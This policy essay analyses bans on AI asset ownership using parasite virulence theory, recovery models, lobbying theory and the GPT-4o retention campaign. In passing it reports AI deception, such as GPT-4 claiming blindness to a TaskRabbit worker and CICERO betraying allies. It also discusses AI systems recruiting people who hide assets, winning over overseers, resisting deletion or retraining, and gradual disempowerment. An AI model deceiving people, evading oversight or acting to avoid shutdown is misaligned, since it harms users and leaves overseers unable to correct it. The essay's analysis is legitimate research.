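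Suppose that μ and γ together come to 0.1 a year. Selection then favours an α of 0.1, and the average relationship lasts five years. If the police start removing nominees and the combined rate doubles to 0.2, the favoured harm also doubles, to 0.2, and the average relationship lasts two and a half years. Such systems would also become rarer, because spread at the favoured level of harm is proportional to 1/√(μ + γ) and so falls by about 29 per cent.

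The pressure towards harshness is fairly weak in this example. A system that kept treating people as before would lose 33 per cent of its spread, while one that became twice as harsh would lose 29 per cent, so the harsher system would spread only 6 per cent more. If each nominee had previously led to fewer than about 1.4 others, enforcement would push that number below one, and the system would die out however it treated people.

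It also matters how we measure harm. In this example, the system harms half of all nominees both before and after enforcement begins, but it harms them twice as fast afterwards. Cressler, McLeod and colleagues (2015) warn in *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, a review of theory and experiments, that the share of infected hosts that die and the rate at which they die can even evolve in opposite directions.

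They add that a shorter life for the host may not favour more virulence if virulence itself affects the other causes of death. When sick animals are easier for predators to catch, for example, a milder parasite can do better. Enforcement could have the same effect if nominees whom a system treats badly are more likely to complain to the police. The table compares police who remove nominees at random with police who remove them at a rate equal to α, the harm the nominees suffer.

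| | No enforcement | Removal at random | Removal in proportion to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly rate of loss unrelated to harm (μ + γ) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Favoured yearly rate of harm (α) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Average length of a relationship | 5 years | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| Spread, compared with no enforcement | 100% | 71% | 71% |

Removal at random and removal in proportion to harm reduce spread equally, but the first doubles the favoured level of harm and the second halves it. These results assume a trade-off of a particular shape, which nobody has measured for AI systems and nominees.

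### Evidence from rabbits, bacteria and chickens

The best-known case is the myxoma virus, which Australia released in 1950 to control European rabbits. The original strain killed 99.8 per cent of the rabbits it infected, typically in 10 to 12 days (Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues, 2022, *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia*). Mosquitoes and fleas pick up the virus from the skin of living rabbits, so a rabbit that survived longer could infect more rabbits. Within two years, slightly milder strains dominated, even though people were still releasing the original one (*Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents*).

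From 1951 to 1980, most strains of the myxoma virus still killed between 60 and 95 per cent of laboratory rabbits. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* explains that the mildest strains failed to take over because the rabbits' immune systems could control them. *Virus shedding kinetics and unconventional virulence tradeoffs* notes that researchers first described the trade-off as one in which harsher strains lose hosts to death and milder ones lose them to recovery. An AI system could face a similar trade-off if people find it easy to leave one that makes few demands on them.

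Wild rabbits then evolved resistance, and the virus became more lethal again. Kerr and colleagues tested five strains collected in 2012 on laboratory rabbits with no resistance, and three of the strains killed every animal. They see this as an arms race between the virus and the rabbits. If people likewise grew warier of AI persuasion, the systems that could still recruit them might be especially dangerous to anyone who had not become wary.

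The strongest support for the theory comes from experiments on how parasites pass from host to host. A parasite that passes only from parent to offspring cannot spread unless its host survives and reproduces, so it should evolve to do less harm. Cressler and colleagues report strong evidence for this. In several studies, parasites made to pass more often from parent to offspring became less harmful, while those that relied more on infecting unrelated hosts became more harmful. One experiment used the phage λ, a virus of bacteria that can either burst a cell and infect others or insert itself into the cell's genes and pass to its descendants. The more harmful strain dominated early in an epidemic, when uninfected cells were plentiful, and the milder strain took over as those cells grew scarce. The researchers had predicted both phases with a mathematical model.

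An AI system that spreads because its operator prospers and pays for more copies resembles a parasite that passes from parent to offspring. Such a system does badly if it ruins the operator. A system that moves from one hired nominee to the next resembles a parasite that spreads between unrelated hosts. An asset ban could favour either kind, because a clause like Ohio's ties the system's growth to the operator's fortunes, but the ban also makes outside nominees more useful. The phage result suggests that systems of the second kind would be most harmful at first, while many potential recruits had never dealt with one.

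The prediction about enforcement has had mixed results. Nidelet, Koella and Kaltz (2009), in *Effects of shortened host life span*, tested it on a bacterium that infects *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism. They killed infected hosts after either 11 or 14 days, used the parasites to infect new hosts, and repeated this 13 times. They then put single infected hosts in separate cultures. In the early-killing group, 32.0 per cent of these cultures died out, compared with 17.8 per cent in the late-killing group. This fits the theory, since the parasites whose hosts had shorter lives became more harmful.

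In *Complex interactions in the life cycle of a simple parasite*, Silva and Koella (2025) bred one group of mosquito parasites for early transmission and another for late transmission over six host generations. Contrary to the theory, the group that spent longer in its hosts killed them sooner. An earlier experiment on water fleas also contradicted the theory, because replacing 80 per cent of the hosts made the parasite milder. Cressler and colleagues report a later explanation that frequent deaths left fewer hosts with several strains competing inside them, and that such competition favours harsh strains. The same could apply to people whom several AI systems are trying to use at once. Enforcement could make the systems less harmful by reducing the competition for each nominee.

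Protecting hosts can also help deadlier strains spread. Vaccines against Marek's disease, a viral disease of chickens, keep birds alive but don't stop them from catching or spreading the virus. In *Imperfect Vaccination Can Enhance the Transmission of Highly Virulent Pathogens* (2015), Read, Baigent and colleagues put groups of ten infected chickens with ten unvaccinated companions. When the infected birds were also unvaccinated, the two deadliest strains killed all of them within ten days, before they infected any companions. Vaccinated birds infected with the same strains lived for 30 days or more, and all their companions caught the disease and died.

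The virus has become much deadlier since the 1950s, but Read and colleagues do not claim that vaccination caused this. Farmers halved the lifespan of meat chickens, which could also have favoured harsher strains. *Livestock disease resilience* notes that direct evidence from transmission studies was still lacking, and that birds infected by vaccinated companions were less likely to fall ill than those infected by unvaccinated ones. Bull and Antia (2022) write in *Which ‘imperfect vaccines’ encourage the evolution of higher virulence?* that the original theory of such vaccines relied heavily on one form of trade-off.

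Compensation for nominees could act like a leaky vaccine. If an insurer repaid people for losses an AI system caused them, they could afford to keep helping it, and a harsh system would lose fewer helpers. Paying people only after they left would have the opposite effect, because it would speed up recovery.

The theory is better at explaining why parasites need not become harmless than at predicting how harmful a given parasite will be. Cressler and colleagues found that researchers had seldom demonstrated the trade-off itself, partly because few experiments measure the rates used in the models. *The roles of environmental variation and parasite survival in virulence–transmission relationships* compiled 22 studies of parasites that spread through the environment and found no common relationship between virulence and transmission. The theory gives a reason to worry that AI systems would become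 more harmful under a ban that keeps breaking up their relationships with nominees, but there isn't enough evidence to expect this.

### From parasites to AI personas

The post that extended Lopez's comparison between chatbot personas and parasites discusses what this theory would predict about the personas. It treats the parasite as a pattern of information that can exist in both models and people, and the persona as only a symptom. A persona could then sincerely want to help its user while the underlying pattern spread in a way that harmed the user. If so, neither kindness nor honesty would show that a persona was harmless.

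The post predicts that the patterns will specialise by how they spread. Some depend on a long relationship with one user, while others spread through prompts posted for strangers, messages between AI systems, or text that developers later use for training. Patterns that need a person's continuing help should become milder, and those that can spread without it may become harsher. This prediction is more tentative than the one about specialisation. The post also proposes a test, in which finding that the personas still looked and behaved much alike in late 2026 would be evidence against strong selection.

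The commenters gave only impressions of what happened next. A forum moderator estimated that posts of this kind had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier number. Another reader argued that new cases stopped appearing in large numbers when GPT-4o disappeared, which, if true, would again suggest that the personas depended mainly on the model.

A more basic objection is that AI, unlike a virus, does not have to wait for selection. A language model can predict how a reader will respond and rewrite its message before sending it. It can also treat people differently, as the therapy chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment did when it gave harmful encouragement only to vulnerable users. A planning system could do little harm to a nominee it needed for years and much more to one it needed for a week. The simple virulence models leave out this variation because they give each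 strain a single level of harm.

The post's author replied that planning and selection can work together. An AI system might keep messages that spread even if it doesn't understand why they do, just as people kept methods of preparing food that worked without knowing why. Selection could also get past defences that stop a schemer. If developers learned to detect bad intentions, they would still miss patterns that spread through sincere good intentions.

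The objection most weakens the post's predictions about specialisation and pace, since a system that plans could change its methods in a day. It weakens the argument about short relationships less, because a system that expected the police to arrest its nominee next month would have a reason to take what it could from him now, whether that behaviour came from planning or selection.

### Recovery after failures

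People can choose which AI systems to help, whereas hosts in the virulence models do not choose which parasites to support. Lo and Zhao build a model around this choice, separate from their model of penalties. Copies of an AI lineage share a trained network and infrastructure, so one failure can disable them all at once. Afterwards, either people restore the copies or the lineage restores itself.

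Let p be the probability of such a shock in any AI generation, and c the fraction of its normal growth that a copy gives up by serving people. After a shock, people restore a copy that served them with probability s and a copy that did not with probability 1 − s, so s is their targeting accuracy. People's capacity to restore copies is h_H, and the lineage's own capacity is h_A. If people help only after shocks and s is above one half, selection favours lineages in which the share of copies serving people is

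f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

A result below 0 counts as 0, and one above 1 counts as 1. The term p/c is the value of service as insurance. Growth compounds over generations, so one unrepaired shock can undo many good years, and a lineage can benefit from giving up some growth to earn help for when a shock comes. The term with 1 − s is a deduction for help that reaches copies that did nothing to earn it, and the term with h_A/h_H is a deduction for the lineage's ability to recover alone.

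The table applies the formula to a 2 per cent chance of a shock and a 10 per cent cost of service.

| Targeting accuracy | No self-restoration | Self-restoration at 0.1 of human capacity | Self-restoration at 0.2 of human capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20.0% | 10.2% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 14.6% | 3.7% | 0% |
| 90% | 7.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

No service survives once self-restoration reaches about 0.20 of human capacity, however accurately people direct their help. Service also disappears if that accuracy is below about 85.5 per cent, even in a lineage that cannot restore itself. Dependence alone does not preserve service, because selection removes it if people help every copy equally.

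The formula also assumes that copies act independently, so some can serve people while others do not. Lo and Zhao find that if all copies of a lineage act alike in each generation, selection favours either full service or none. With the same shock rate and cost, and perfect targeting, selection then favours full service only if self-restoration is below about 0.006 of human capacity. Copies of one model tend to behave alike, so the threshold of 0.20 may be too high.

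Rewards in ordinary times can do much more to encourage full service than rescue after a disaster. In the model, selection favours full service when 2s − 1, where s is accuracy, multiplied by the reward as a fraction of normal growth, is at least as large as the cost. With 90 per cent accuracy and a 10 per cent cost, a reward of 12.5 per cent is enough, however rare shocks are. Customers already provide such rewards when they pay for useful systems and cancel useless ones, provided they can tell the two apart.

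### Owned assets as a means of recovery

Lo and Zhao do not discuss asset ownership, but assets could be part of a lineage's capacity to restore itself. A system with savings could rent new servers after a failure without anyone first deciding that it deserved them. On this interpretation, an asset ban keeps h_A low, which preserves a reason to serve people. In the table, a ban that cut self-restoration from 0.1 to zero while accuracy stayed at 95 per cent would raise the share of copies serving people from 3.7 to 14.6 per cent.

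Nominees complicate this because a nominee who rents servers for a system because he likes it, or because it pays him, restores it whether or not it has done people any good. In the model, that lowers targeting accuracy. If the ban in this example also reduced accuracy from 95 to 87.5 per cent, the two effects would cancel out, and if accuracy fell to 85 per cent, service would disappear. A nominee who obeyed every instruction would be even worse, because the system would in effect be restoring itself with his money.

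Lo and Zhao also let a lineage choose how to insure itself, by serving people or by investing in its own recovery. Selection then favours whichever option provides more restoration per unit of growth given up, and it switches abruptly when the other option becomes better. With 95 per cent accuracy, a 10 per cent loss of growth and human capacity set at 1, service provides 9 units. If investing in assets provided 12 units, selection would favour no service at all, and a ban that cut this to 6 would bring service back. If investing provided 30 units, a ban that cut this to 15 would change nothing. A ban that halves the restoration from investment could therefore have a large effect on how AI systems treat people or none, depending on how productive their investments were to begin with.

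Dependence can also weaken without any investment. If people can restore only a fixed number of copies, each copy's share of that help shrinks as AI systems multiply, while its capacity to restore itself stays the same. A lineage that can grow without help eventually becomes so large that serving people is no longer worthwhile for it. An asset ban would delay this only to the extent that it slowed the lineage's growth or limited its capacity to restore itself.

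Accurate targeting may be even harder to sustain. Finding out which systems benefit people takes effort, and those who make no effort share the result. In the model, people who check carefully have fewer descendants than those who do not, unless enough of the benefit comes back to them and enough others are also checking. Human generations are too slow for this to matter soon, but companies face a similar temptation to save money by leaving the checking to competitors.

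### Whether people would hold their own

Selection may favour some service to people, but too little to sustain the human population. Lo and Zhao assume that AI copies that serve people help the human population grow, that the rest harm it, and that both effects increase as AI becomes more abundant. If the two effects are equally strong and have no upper limit, at least half of the copies must serve people to keep the human population from shrinking. In the example with a 2 per cent shock rate, selection never favours more than 20 per cent of copies serving people. If AI can also outgrow people without their help, the human population in the model shrinks towards zero.

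Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of parameters from ranges they thought reasonable to see how often selection favours enough service. Even with no self-restoration, it did so in only 2.4 per cent of them. Adding a reward worth 20 per cent of normal growth raised that to 36.4 per cent. Nobody knows the true ranges, so these figures are not probabilities of survival, but they suggest that steady rewards matter more than dependence on rescue.

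If AI cannot restore itself at all, a declining human population can restore fewer copies, so each shock does more damage to the AI population and its harmful influence shrinks. Under Lo and Zhao's assumptions, the human population then cannot fall to zero, even if selection favours very little service. This is the model's best argument for an asset ban, but it requires AI to depend completely on people. A system that owned nothing could still recover alone if it could copy itself onto other people's computers without permission.

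When AI can partly restore itself, luck can decide the outcome. A growing human population can restore more copies, which makes serving people more valuable to AI lineages and helps the population grow further. A decline reinforces itself in the same way. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations that differed only in when the shocks happened. In 52 per cent of them, the share of copies serving people rose high enough within ten human generations to secure lasting human growth. Early shocks helped because they held AI back while people were still gaining ground.

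People could also survive but lose control. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, imagines children inheriting AI systems derived from their parents' systems, so selection would act on person and system together. Like a parasite that passes from parent to offspring, such a system could not prosper for long by ruining its hosts. But Rainey compares the possible result to mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. They descend from free-living bacteria, have lost most of their genes, and now work under the control of the cell's nucleus. Something similar could happen inside companies that copy their AI systems into new firms. Rainey expects such companies to hire, train and keep people according to how well they comply with the AI's routines.

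## Whether people who profit from AI-controlled wealth would lobby for AI rights

People who depend on an AI system may also try to change the law for its benefit. Money that a system controls can provide salaries, dividends, grants or gains on tokens, and everyone who receives it has a reason to keep the system running. Under an asset ban, a nominee could steal that money, or a court could dissolve the company that holds it. The people it supports might therefore lobby to let AI systems own property openly, so a ban could create a movement for its own repeal.

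### Olson's theory of organised interests

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often beat large ones in politics. A favourable law benefits every member of a group, including those who did nothing to win it, so each member is tempted to leave the work to others. Suppose that a law is worth V to the whole group, that one member gets a fraction F of this, and that a campaign costs C. That member would pay for the whole campaign alone if

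F × V > C

Suppose AI-controlled assets pay ten people $1 million a year each, and the arrangement costs ten million other people $2 a year each. Any one of the ten would gain by paying for a $500,000 campaign to protect it. The public loses $20 million a year, twice what the ten receive, but nobody would spend more than a few dollars to prevent it.

Olson argues that large groups organise mainly when members get a reward that outsiders do not, such as a trade union's insurance. An AI system with money could offer such a reward by giving grants only to people who campaigned on its behalf. A company run by an AI system could also campaign directly, because US companies may spend unlimited amounts on election advertising that they do not coordinate with candidates.

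Olson's theory helps to predict who will organise, but what they ask for depends on how they make their money.

### What each group would want

A nominee would probably oppose AI ownership, because his position depends on the ban. The nominee in the earlier example earned $40,000 a year for holding $1 million, and could take the money in a dispute with the system. He would lose both advantages if the system could own the money itself. The economist Bruce Yandle described a similar case in 1983, in which bootleggers and Baptists both gained from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. A nominee who risked prosecution might want the law changed, but only to make his own role legal.

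People paid from AI-controlled assets have more reason to fear a dishonest nominee. Suppose a researcher receives $20,000 a year from assets in a nominee's name, and there is a 5 per cent chance each year that the nominee steals them. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the researcher's future payments are worth about $133,000, compared with $200,000 if they were certain. Letting the AI system hold title would be worth at most the difference, about $67,000. A trust that the researcher could enforce in court would provide most of that benefit, about $48,000, if it cut the annual risk to 1 per cent, and it would require no new rights for AI.

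Employees and investors in an AI-run company would want the company protected. They could ask for secure limited liability or for rules that let software manage a company, and the company would still hold the assets.

Token holders want a high price. AI ownership could even worry them, because an AI free to sell its tokens could crash the price. Ayrey's promise to leave the holdings in Truth Terminal's wallet alone may have reassured some people who bought the same tokens.

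Developers and operators would lose money if AI systems kept their own earnings. Some might still want AI systems to be legal persons so that the systems would be liable for accidents. Cody Maynard, the sponsor of Oklahoma's personhood bill, gave this as a reason for the bill in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood*. But a firm that wants to limit its liability can already put its AI system in a subsidiary and keep control of the money.

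People who are attached to a particular model want it to keep running unchanged. Giving the model a right to own money would do little for them by itself, because the developer would still own the model and could withdraw it. They would need a right to continued access, or the model would need a right not to be shut down.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The users who campaigned for GPT-4o asked mostly for access. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and restored it within days. Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts during the first protest in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*. About 27 per cent of the posts expressed attachment to the model, for example as a companion, and 13 per cent described relying on it for practical purposes such as work. Lai links the way OpenAI took away users' choice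 to their turn from private grief to collective protest, although the study could show only an association. These users generally claimed rights for themselves. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT after all. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. More than 22,000 people signed a petition to keep it, according to razomua.media's *Over 22,000 signatures to keep GPT‑4o*. *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Users* argued that paying customers should decide which model they use. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) objected to the "unethical liquidation of a sophisticated cognitive asset", which describes the model as valuable property and not as a possible owner of property.

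OpenAI went ahead with retiring GPT-4o on 13 February. Some users had already started building their own versions, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), the largest study of the campaign's demands, covers 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Of these posts, 27,560 contained a specific demand, and some contained several.

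| Demand | Share of posts that made a demand |
|---|---|
| That OpenAI explain and answer for its decisions | 46% |
| Continued or restored access | 42% |
| An end to changes in the model's behaviour | 21% |
| More control for users over which model they use | 20% |
| Rights and welfare of people or AI | 12% |
| Long-term preservation or independent use | 4% |

The category for rights and welfare covers claims about both humans and AI, so fewer than 12 per cent of these posts can have been mainly demands for AI rights. None of Wu's categories concerns AI property. The figures are approximate, because a language model sorted the posts and Wu had not yet tested how reliably it classified demands.

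The campaign partly fits Olson's theory. A tiny share of users, who posted almost ten times each on average, won the model another six months while most customers had little reason to care. They could not stop the retirement, but OpenAI credits their feedback with shaping the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so the campaign may have helped pass on some of GPT-4o's manner to its successors. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal, as GPT-4o did without owning anything or paying anyone.

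### Groups that advocate AI rights

A few organisations want AI systems to have rights or moral standing. The United Foundation of AI Rights, which the Texas businessman Michael Samadi founded with a chatbot called Maya, campaigns to protect AI systems from deletion and forced obedience. The Sentience Institute, a research group, aims to widen the range of beings that people treat as morally important. At a "Coevolution Conference" in Berkeley in December 2026, language models talked with attendees through loudspeakers, according to Gault (2026) in *Americans Don’t Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It*.

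People with other main concerns have also opposed the exclusion laws. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which brings lawsuits on behalf of animals such as elephants, has challenged Utah's law, arguing that it breaches the separation of powers. An article in The Regulatory Review listed the case as pending. Tony Rost, who wrote the article and heads an organisation called The Harder Problem, wants the laws to expire or come up for review as the science of consciousness develops, but does not call for AI systems to own property now.

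These groups seem to act more from moral concern than from financial interest. The foundation that Ayrey was building for Truth Terminal comes closer to the predicted lobby, because it would have both a fortune associated with an AI system and the aim of protecting that system's autonomy, though even in this case the belief came before the money.

### Crypto and AI money in US elections

Industries with large stakes in technology policy have spent heavily on US elections, mostly through super PACs. These political committees can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot give money to candidates. The cryptocurrency industry set the pattern in 2024, when a super PAC called Fairshake and its affiliates spent about $139 million on 58 congressional races, according to Blockport's *Crypto Built Political Machine That Reshaped U.S. Elections*. The financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange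 Commission, then dropped cases against crypto firms, and Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which regulates stablecoins.

AI investors and executives copied the approach for the 2026 midterm elections. The table shows what the main networks wanted.

| Network | Main supporters | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Fairshake | Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange | Favourable rules for digital assets |
| Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Light regulation, with one national set of rules that overrides state laws |
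| Public First | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei | Stronger safeguards |

None of these aims involves rights for AI. According to Axios' *GOP to crypto* (2026), the Clarity Act, the crypto industry's priority in Congress, would define how the government regulates digital assets. That could make AI-controlled tokens easier to trade, but people or companies would still own them. The funders fit Olson's description of a few members with large stakes, and they asked for laws that would help their own businesses.

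Leading the Future could still undo asset bans by accident. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the group's campaign to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. If Congress passed a broad law overriding state AI rules, it might also override a state's asset ban, depending on its wording, even if nobody had publicly argued that AI should own assets.

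The spending achieved little in November. Crypto committees spent more than $170 million, according to *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026), while *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* (Lang and Price, 2026) puts the industry's total at roughly $200 million. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million in spending went on candidates who lost. The industry spent $64 million trying to keep one critic, Sherrod Brown of Ohio, out of the Senate, but he won. The Senate had already blocked the Clarity Act in September.

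*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI committees spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats. The two AI networks put $21.3 million into one New York primary, on opposite sides, and largely avoided close races after that. Shortly before the election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, which campaign-finance observers attributed to public hostility. On election day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

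The defeats do not show that money has no influence, because crypto's committees had spent more than twice as much supporting Republicans as supporting Democrats, and the Democrats had a very good year. But Olson's theory depends on the public barely paying attention, and voters had begun to pay attention to AI. A lobby that openly asked for AI property rights would therefore probably do worse than one that asked for a technical change to company law.

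### Alaska's Permanent Fund dividend

Payments to a large public can also create a political constituency. Alaskans voted in 1976 to put part of the state's oil revenue into an investment fund, and since 1982 nearly every resident has received a yearly dividend from it. Jay Hammond, the governor who championed the dividend, hoped recipients would defend the fund against politicians who wanted to spend the money. In 1999, about 83 per cent of voters rejected using some of the fund's earnings to help balance the state budget.

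Hundreds of thousands of people with small stakes were more effective than Olson would have expected because they did not need to organise. Voting against the proposal took almost no effort, and everyone could see what a smaller cheque would mean.

The dividend's supporters have been less careful to protect the fund itself. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the payment to $1,022, about half what the usual formula would have produced. Two years later Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising full dividends and back payments, which would have taken more money out of the fund. Since then, legislators have usually paid less than the formula amount.

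An AI-run company that sent small payments to many voters might win similar protection. A fund that earned $10 million a year could pay ten people $1 million each, which suits lobbying, or 10,000 people $1,000 each, which suits elections. Alaska's experience suggests that the 10,000 would defend their payments and might demand larger ones, even at the system's expense. They would have no obvious reason to care whether the legal owner was the system, a company or a trust.

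### Votes in legislatures and opinion polls

There is little sign of an AI-rights lobby in the state legislatures. Besides the 94 to 2 vote in Oklahoma's House, FastDemocracy records a vote of 93 to 2 on Tennessee's law, and AI Law Wiki's *Tennessee AI Personhood Bill SB 837 2026* records a Senate vote of 26 to 6. Oklahoma's bill then stalled, and LegiList's *HB 3546* shows no action after 21 April 2026. President Trump had told states to stop regulating AI on their own, which is a more likely explanation than lobbying for AI rights. Maynard told HPPR that he would look for ways to bring back some of his AI proposals.

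Lopsided votes are weak evidence about the future because legislators risked offending almost nobody. Hardly anyone yet receives income that depends on an AI system's right to own property.

Public opinion is less one-sided than the votes but has moved against AI. Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) reports that, in a November 2026 survey of 1,344 US adults, 69 per cent would ban the creation of sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel, and 85 per cent wanted AI to be subservient to humans. According to Gault, 31 per cent supported legal rights for AI, down from 37 per cent in 2021.

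A minority of 31 per cent could still matter if its members cared much more than everyone else. But the survey question was about legal rights in general, and someone who would forbid cruelty to a sentient machine might not want it to have a bank account. In the same survey, 51 per cent supported welfare standards for sentient AI, so many people distinguish protecting AI from giving it rights.

People who use AI for emotional support may be more sympathetic to AI rights. Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* reports a September 2025 survey of 353 such people, in which 38 per cent favoured limited rights for some very advanced AI systems, 8 per cent favoured rights similar to those of humans, and 34 per cent opposed any legal rights. The question was different and the sample was small, so the results do not show how far these users differ from the public.

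### How a ban would affect the lobby

If AI systems could own property, the people they paid would have a reason to oppose any later ban, since it would threaten their income. Banning AI ownership from the start would keep that constituency from forming. AI ownership, like money market funds, would be easier to limit before many people relied on it.

A ban would not stop people from profiting from AI-controlled assets. If it made AI systems poorer but more reliant on people, as in the two-channel example, more people might have a stake in a smaller fortune, but most of them would have reasons to defend the arrangement that pays them. Nominees would want to keep the ban, while employees, investors and suppliers would want company law to leave the software in charge. Delaware's officials already have a similar interest, because they expect a new type of company for AI to bring in revenue. A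 ban would therefore probably weaken the demand for letting AI systems own assets and strengthen the demand for legal forms that let them control assets they don't own.

The main exception is people who are loyal to the system itself. An asset ban may favour systems that inspire such loyalty, and some chatbot personas have already led their users to argue for AI rights. GPT-4o's users won a concession from one company within days, but changing property law would take many years, as well as money and allies. A ban would keep AI-controlled fortunes small and so delay the point at which a system could pay for that campaign, but a rich admirer could still pay for it.

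## Whether AI that recruits people is more dangerous than AI that owns assets

An asset ban that makes AI systems poorer but better at recruiting does more harm than good only if influence over people is much more dangerous than wealth. In the two-channel example, influence had to be about 3.4 times as harmful as wealth, but nobody has measured the real ratio. Writers on AI risk disagree about which is worse, and some argue that owning property would make AI systems safer.

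### Influence that money cannot buy

A persuasive AI system may get things that a rich one can't buy because they aren't for sale, such as a password, an official's silence or an engineer's decision to leave it running. If a ban causes persuasive systems to spread, they could use the same skill in politics, in computer security and on the people who are supposed to oversee them. A system that has kept the nominees who hold assets for it quiet has also practised hiding something from the authorities, which a system with a lawful bank account has less need to do.

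AI that recruits people is most dangerous to institutions that rely on people's judgement. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that officials use discretion when they apply the law, and that soldiers and police officers can refuse orders. They worry that AI will replace these people. An AI system that won them over instead would weaken the same safeguard, and outsiders would find the change harder to notice because humans would still hold every post.

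Some AI systems have already combined persuasion with deception. Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) gives the example of CICERO, which Meta built to play the strategy game Diplomacy. CICERO outplayed the average human partly by forming alliances with people and then breaking them. The paper also describes a safety test in which GPT-4 had to hire a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle that keeps out bots. When the worker asked why it needed help, GPT-4 pretended to be blind.

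In both cases the deception helped with a task that people had set, so neither shows that a skill learned in one setting carries over to another. In the petition experiments, the models that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures, so even closely related kinds of persuasion may be partly separate skills. A system that charms sympathetic investors might do badly against a safety auditor who expects it to lie. Skill at recruiting people could plausibly transfer to other harms, but this is the least tested part of the case against AI that recruits.

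The claim that influence is hard to confiscate is stronger, because a court can freeze an account but cannot order people to stop trusting a chatbot.

### Wealth that needs nobody's consent

A system that works through people has to keep their cooperation, whereas one with its own money can spend it without their help. Wealth also grows without the owner finding new supporters. At 10 per cent a year, $10 million becomes about $26 million in ten years. With enough wealth, an AI system could stop depending on people and so, as in Lo and Zhao's model of recovery, lose a reason to serve them.

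*Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that corporations without humans could become the most successful in the world, lobbying politicians and suing people. Brakel works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI. He adds that an AI system, unlike a company or a river with legal rights, could become thousands or millions of near-identical copies overnight, with much the same interests.

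Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower danger, which they call gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because these systems need human work and thought. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the US economy, and consumers have money mainly because employers need their labour. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does most of the work, governments could become like states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

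Power in one area then brings power in others, as when the tobacco industry used its money for decades to influence laws and public attitudes. No AI system has to plan this. As in Hendrycks's argument, competition between companies is enough to cause it, and each decision to hand over more work to AI makes sense to the people who make it.

An asset ban would not stop AI from replacing workers, because a company that people own and AI runs can replace them just as thoroughly as a company that AI owns. But the ban would leave the profits with people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that even if nobody earned wages, a small fraction of humans would still own capital that brought in significant income. This is true only as long as AI systems do not acquire most of the capital themselves, which is a reason to support a ban.

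But people may lose power even if they keep legal ownership of assets. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which was rich when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. They include limits on AI ownership among possible measures, but expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more profit a limit prevents, the more there is to gain by evading it, and a country that adopts one may fall behind countries that do not.

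The same paper gives a reason to think AI that recruits people is less dangerous. Harmful ideologies have always needed enough living supporters to sustain them, which has limited the damage they could do. A system that works only through people faces the same limit, but a system that owns its servers and can pay for their upkeep may not. The limit is loose, though, because ideologies that depended on human followers have still driven people to murder, suicide and genocide, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge.

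*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that increases the danger. Jedlička argues that people would notice what was happening and organise against it, and that their reaction would depend on their beliefs, as in a bank run. If he is right, a fortune openly owned by an AI might provoke a backlash long before it became overwhelming. An AI that recruits people could be better at avoiding one. Jedlička lists both attachment and reactance (people's tendency to resist pressure they can feel) among the forces that will shape the spread of AI, and a system that is good with people would presumably cause more attachment and less reactance.

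### Salib and Goldstein's game

Salib and Goldstein, who also helped devise the A-corp, think the law should let advanced AI systems own property because this would make people safer. They mean systems that can plan, have goals that differ from people's, and are strong enough that neither side could be sure of winning a fight. At present a developer owns its AI system and may delete or retrain it. The developer will often want to, because a system that shares 80 per cent of the developer's goals is worth more than one that shares 40 per cent. But the system cannot achieve its own goals if the developer does either.

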